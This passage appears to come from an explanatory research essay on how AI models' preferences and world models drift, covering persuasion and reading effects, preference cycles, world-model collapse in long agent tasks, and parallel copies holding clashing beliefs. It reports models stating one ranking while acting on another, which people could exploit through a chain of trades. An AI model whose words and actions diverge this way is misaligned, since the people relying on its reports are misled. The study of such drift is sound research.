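Grok 4, which took part only in the reading tests, changed 27.2% of its stated views. Specific arguments don't seem to explain the effect of reading, because the shifts didn't consistently shrink when the researchers blanked out the sentences most relevant to each question. They suspect that the general outlook of a long text matters more.

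These figures measure value drift, which need not make a model less coherent. Differences between what a model says and what it does are more worrying. In one-sided persuasion, stated views changed within the first few rounds, while actions kept shifting as the conversation went on. During that time a model could state one ranking and act on another, and someone who alternated between asking for its opinion and offering it choices might be able to lead it through a series of choices that ends where it began.

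A researcher could test this by counting cycles among the same options before, during and after the reading, with a control group that reads an unrelated text of the same length. The form of the answers should also stay the same. *Do Language Models Think Consistently? (2025)* compared the values that models express in short and long answers to everyday dilemmas, and found that agreement varied with the number of arguments the model had to give.

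*Drift No More? (2025)* measured how far models strayed from a user's original instructions over many turns. The drift levelled off, and simple reminders of the goal made it settle at a lower level. The study didn't test models' own preferences. If those behaved the same way, a model's cycle rate would rise to a plateau during a long conversation, and occasional reminders of its ranking would lower that plateau.

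### Losing track of the world

An agent can also fail at a long task because it loses track of the state of the world. Song and Cai (2026), in *World-Model Collapse as a Phase Transition*, tested this in three simulated environments. In one, the agent moves objects between rooms and containers in a set order. After every step it writes down its beliefs about the world, which the researchers compare with the true state.

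Claude Haiku 4.5 solved every puzzle with five things to track and none with 20 or more. A finer search showed that its success rate dropped sharply at about 14. The drop came at about 19 for GPT-4o mini and about 16 for the larger GPT-4o, so the limit didn't simply rise with general ability.

In 71% to 78% of the failed runs near the limit, depending on the model and environment, the agent's picture of the world became unreliable before the first impossible move, typically two steps earlier. For Haiku on the puzzles, the picture's agreement with the true state averaged 84% three steps before that move, then fell to 68%, 51% and 39% over the next three steps.

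The agent's concepts never changed during this collapse, although a graph of it would look like a reset. Its world model contained rooms, containers and objects throughout, but the agent was wrong about which object was where. Its preferences could also have remained perfectly consistent. If the stone buyer believes its best jadeite is still in the storeroom when a carver has already used it, it may turn down a good offer for more jadeite without any change in how it ranks stones.

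The summaries that Guo and colleagues gave their models suggest a way to tell the two problems apart. A researcher can tell the agent the current state of everything. If its choices become consistent again, the agent had lost track of the world. If its choices still form cycles even though it knows exactly which blocks are jadeite and which are nephrite, the problem is how it ranks them.

### What remains when the conversation ends

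A change in a model's weights affects every later conversation, but a change in context lasts only as long as the text that caused it. The next conversation starts from the same weights, so the model returns to its original concepts and whatever coherence they had after training. It loses any confusion from the earlier conversation, along with any repair. If the stone buyer spent an hour working out how to rank jadeite, nephrite and agate, it will have to do so again tomorrow, and it won't get faster with practice. Its cycle rate could rise and fall the same way in each conversation, with no trend across them.

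One model can also run in many conversations at once, and a new fact may reach only some of them. Suppose one copy of the buyer has read that nephrite now sells for $200, while another still believes it sells for $100. A dealer could buy a block from the second copy for $110 and sell it to the first for $190. The workshop would end up with the same block and $80 less, although each copy had coherent preferences and made a trade that looked profitable.

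Shared memory could prevent this, and it would also let changes accumulate. But if the system stores the discovery that jade is two minerals and not the ranking it worked out afterwards, every new conversation begins with the old preferences not yet fully translated into the new concepts. If it stores every ranking it has used, it may retrieve an outdated one, as the models did with old values in a long text. A developer could instead train the model on its past conversations. This would move the new concepts into its weights, where they could be partially believed or unevenly updated, like any other fact learned in training.
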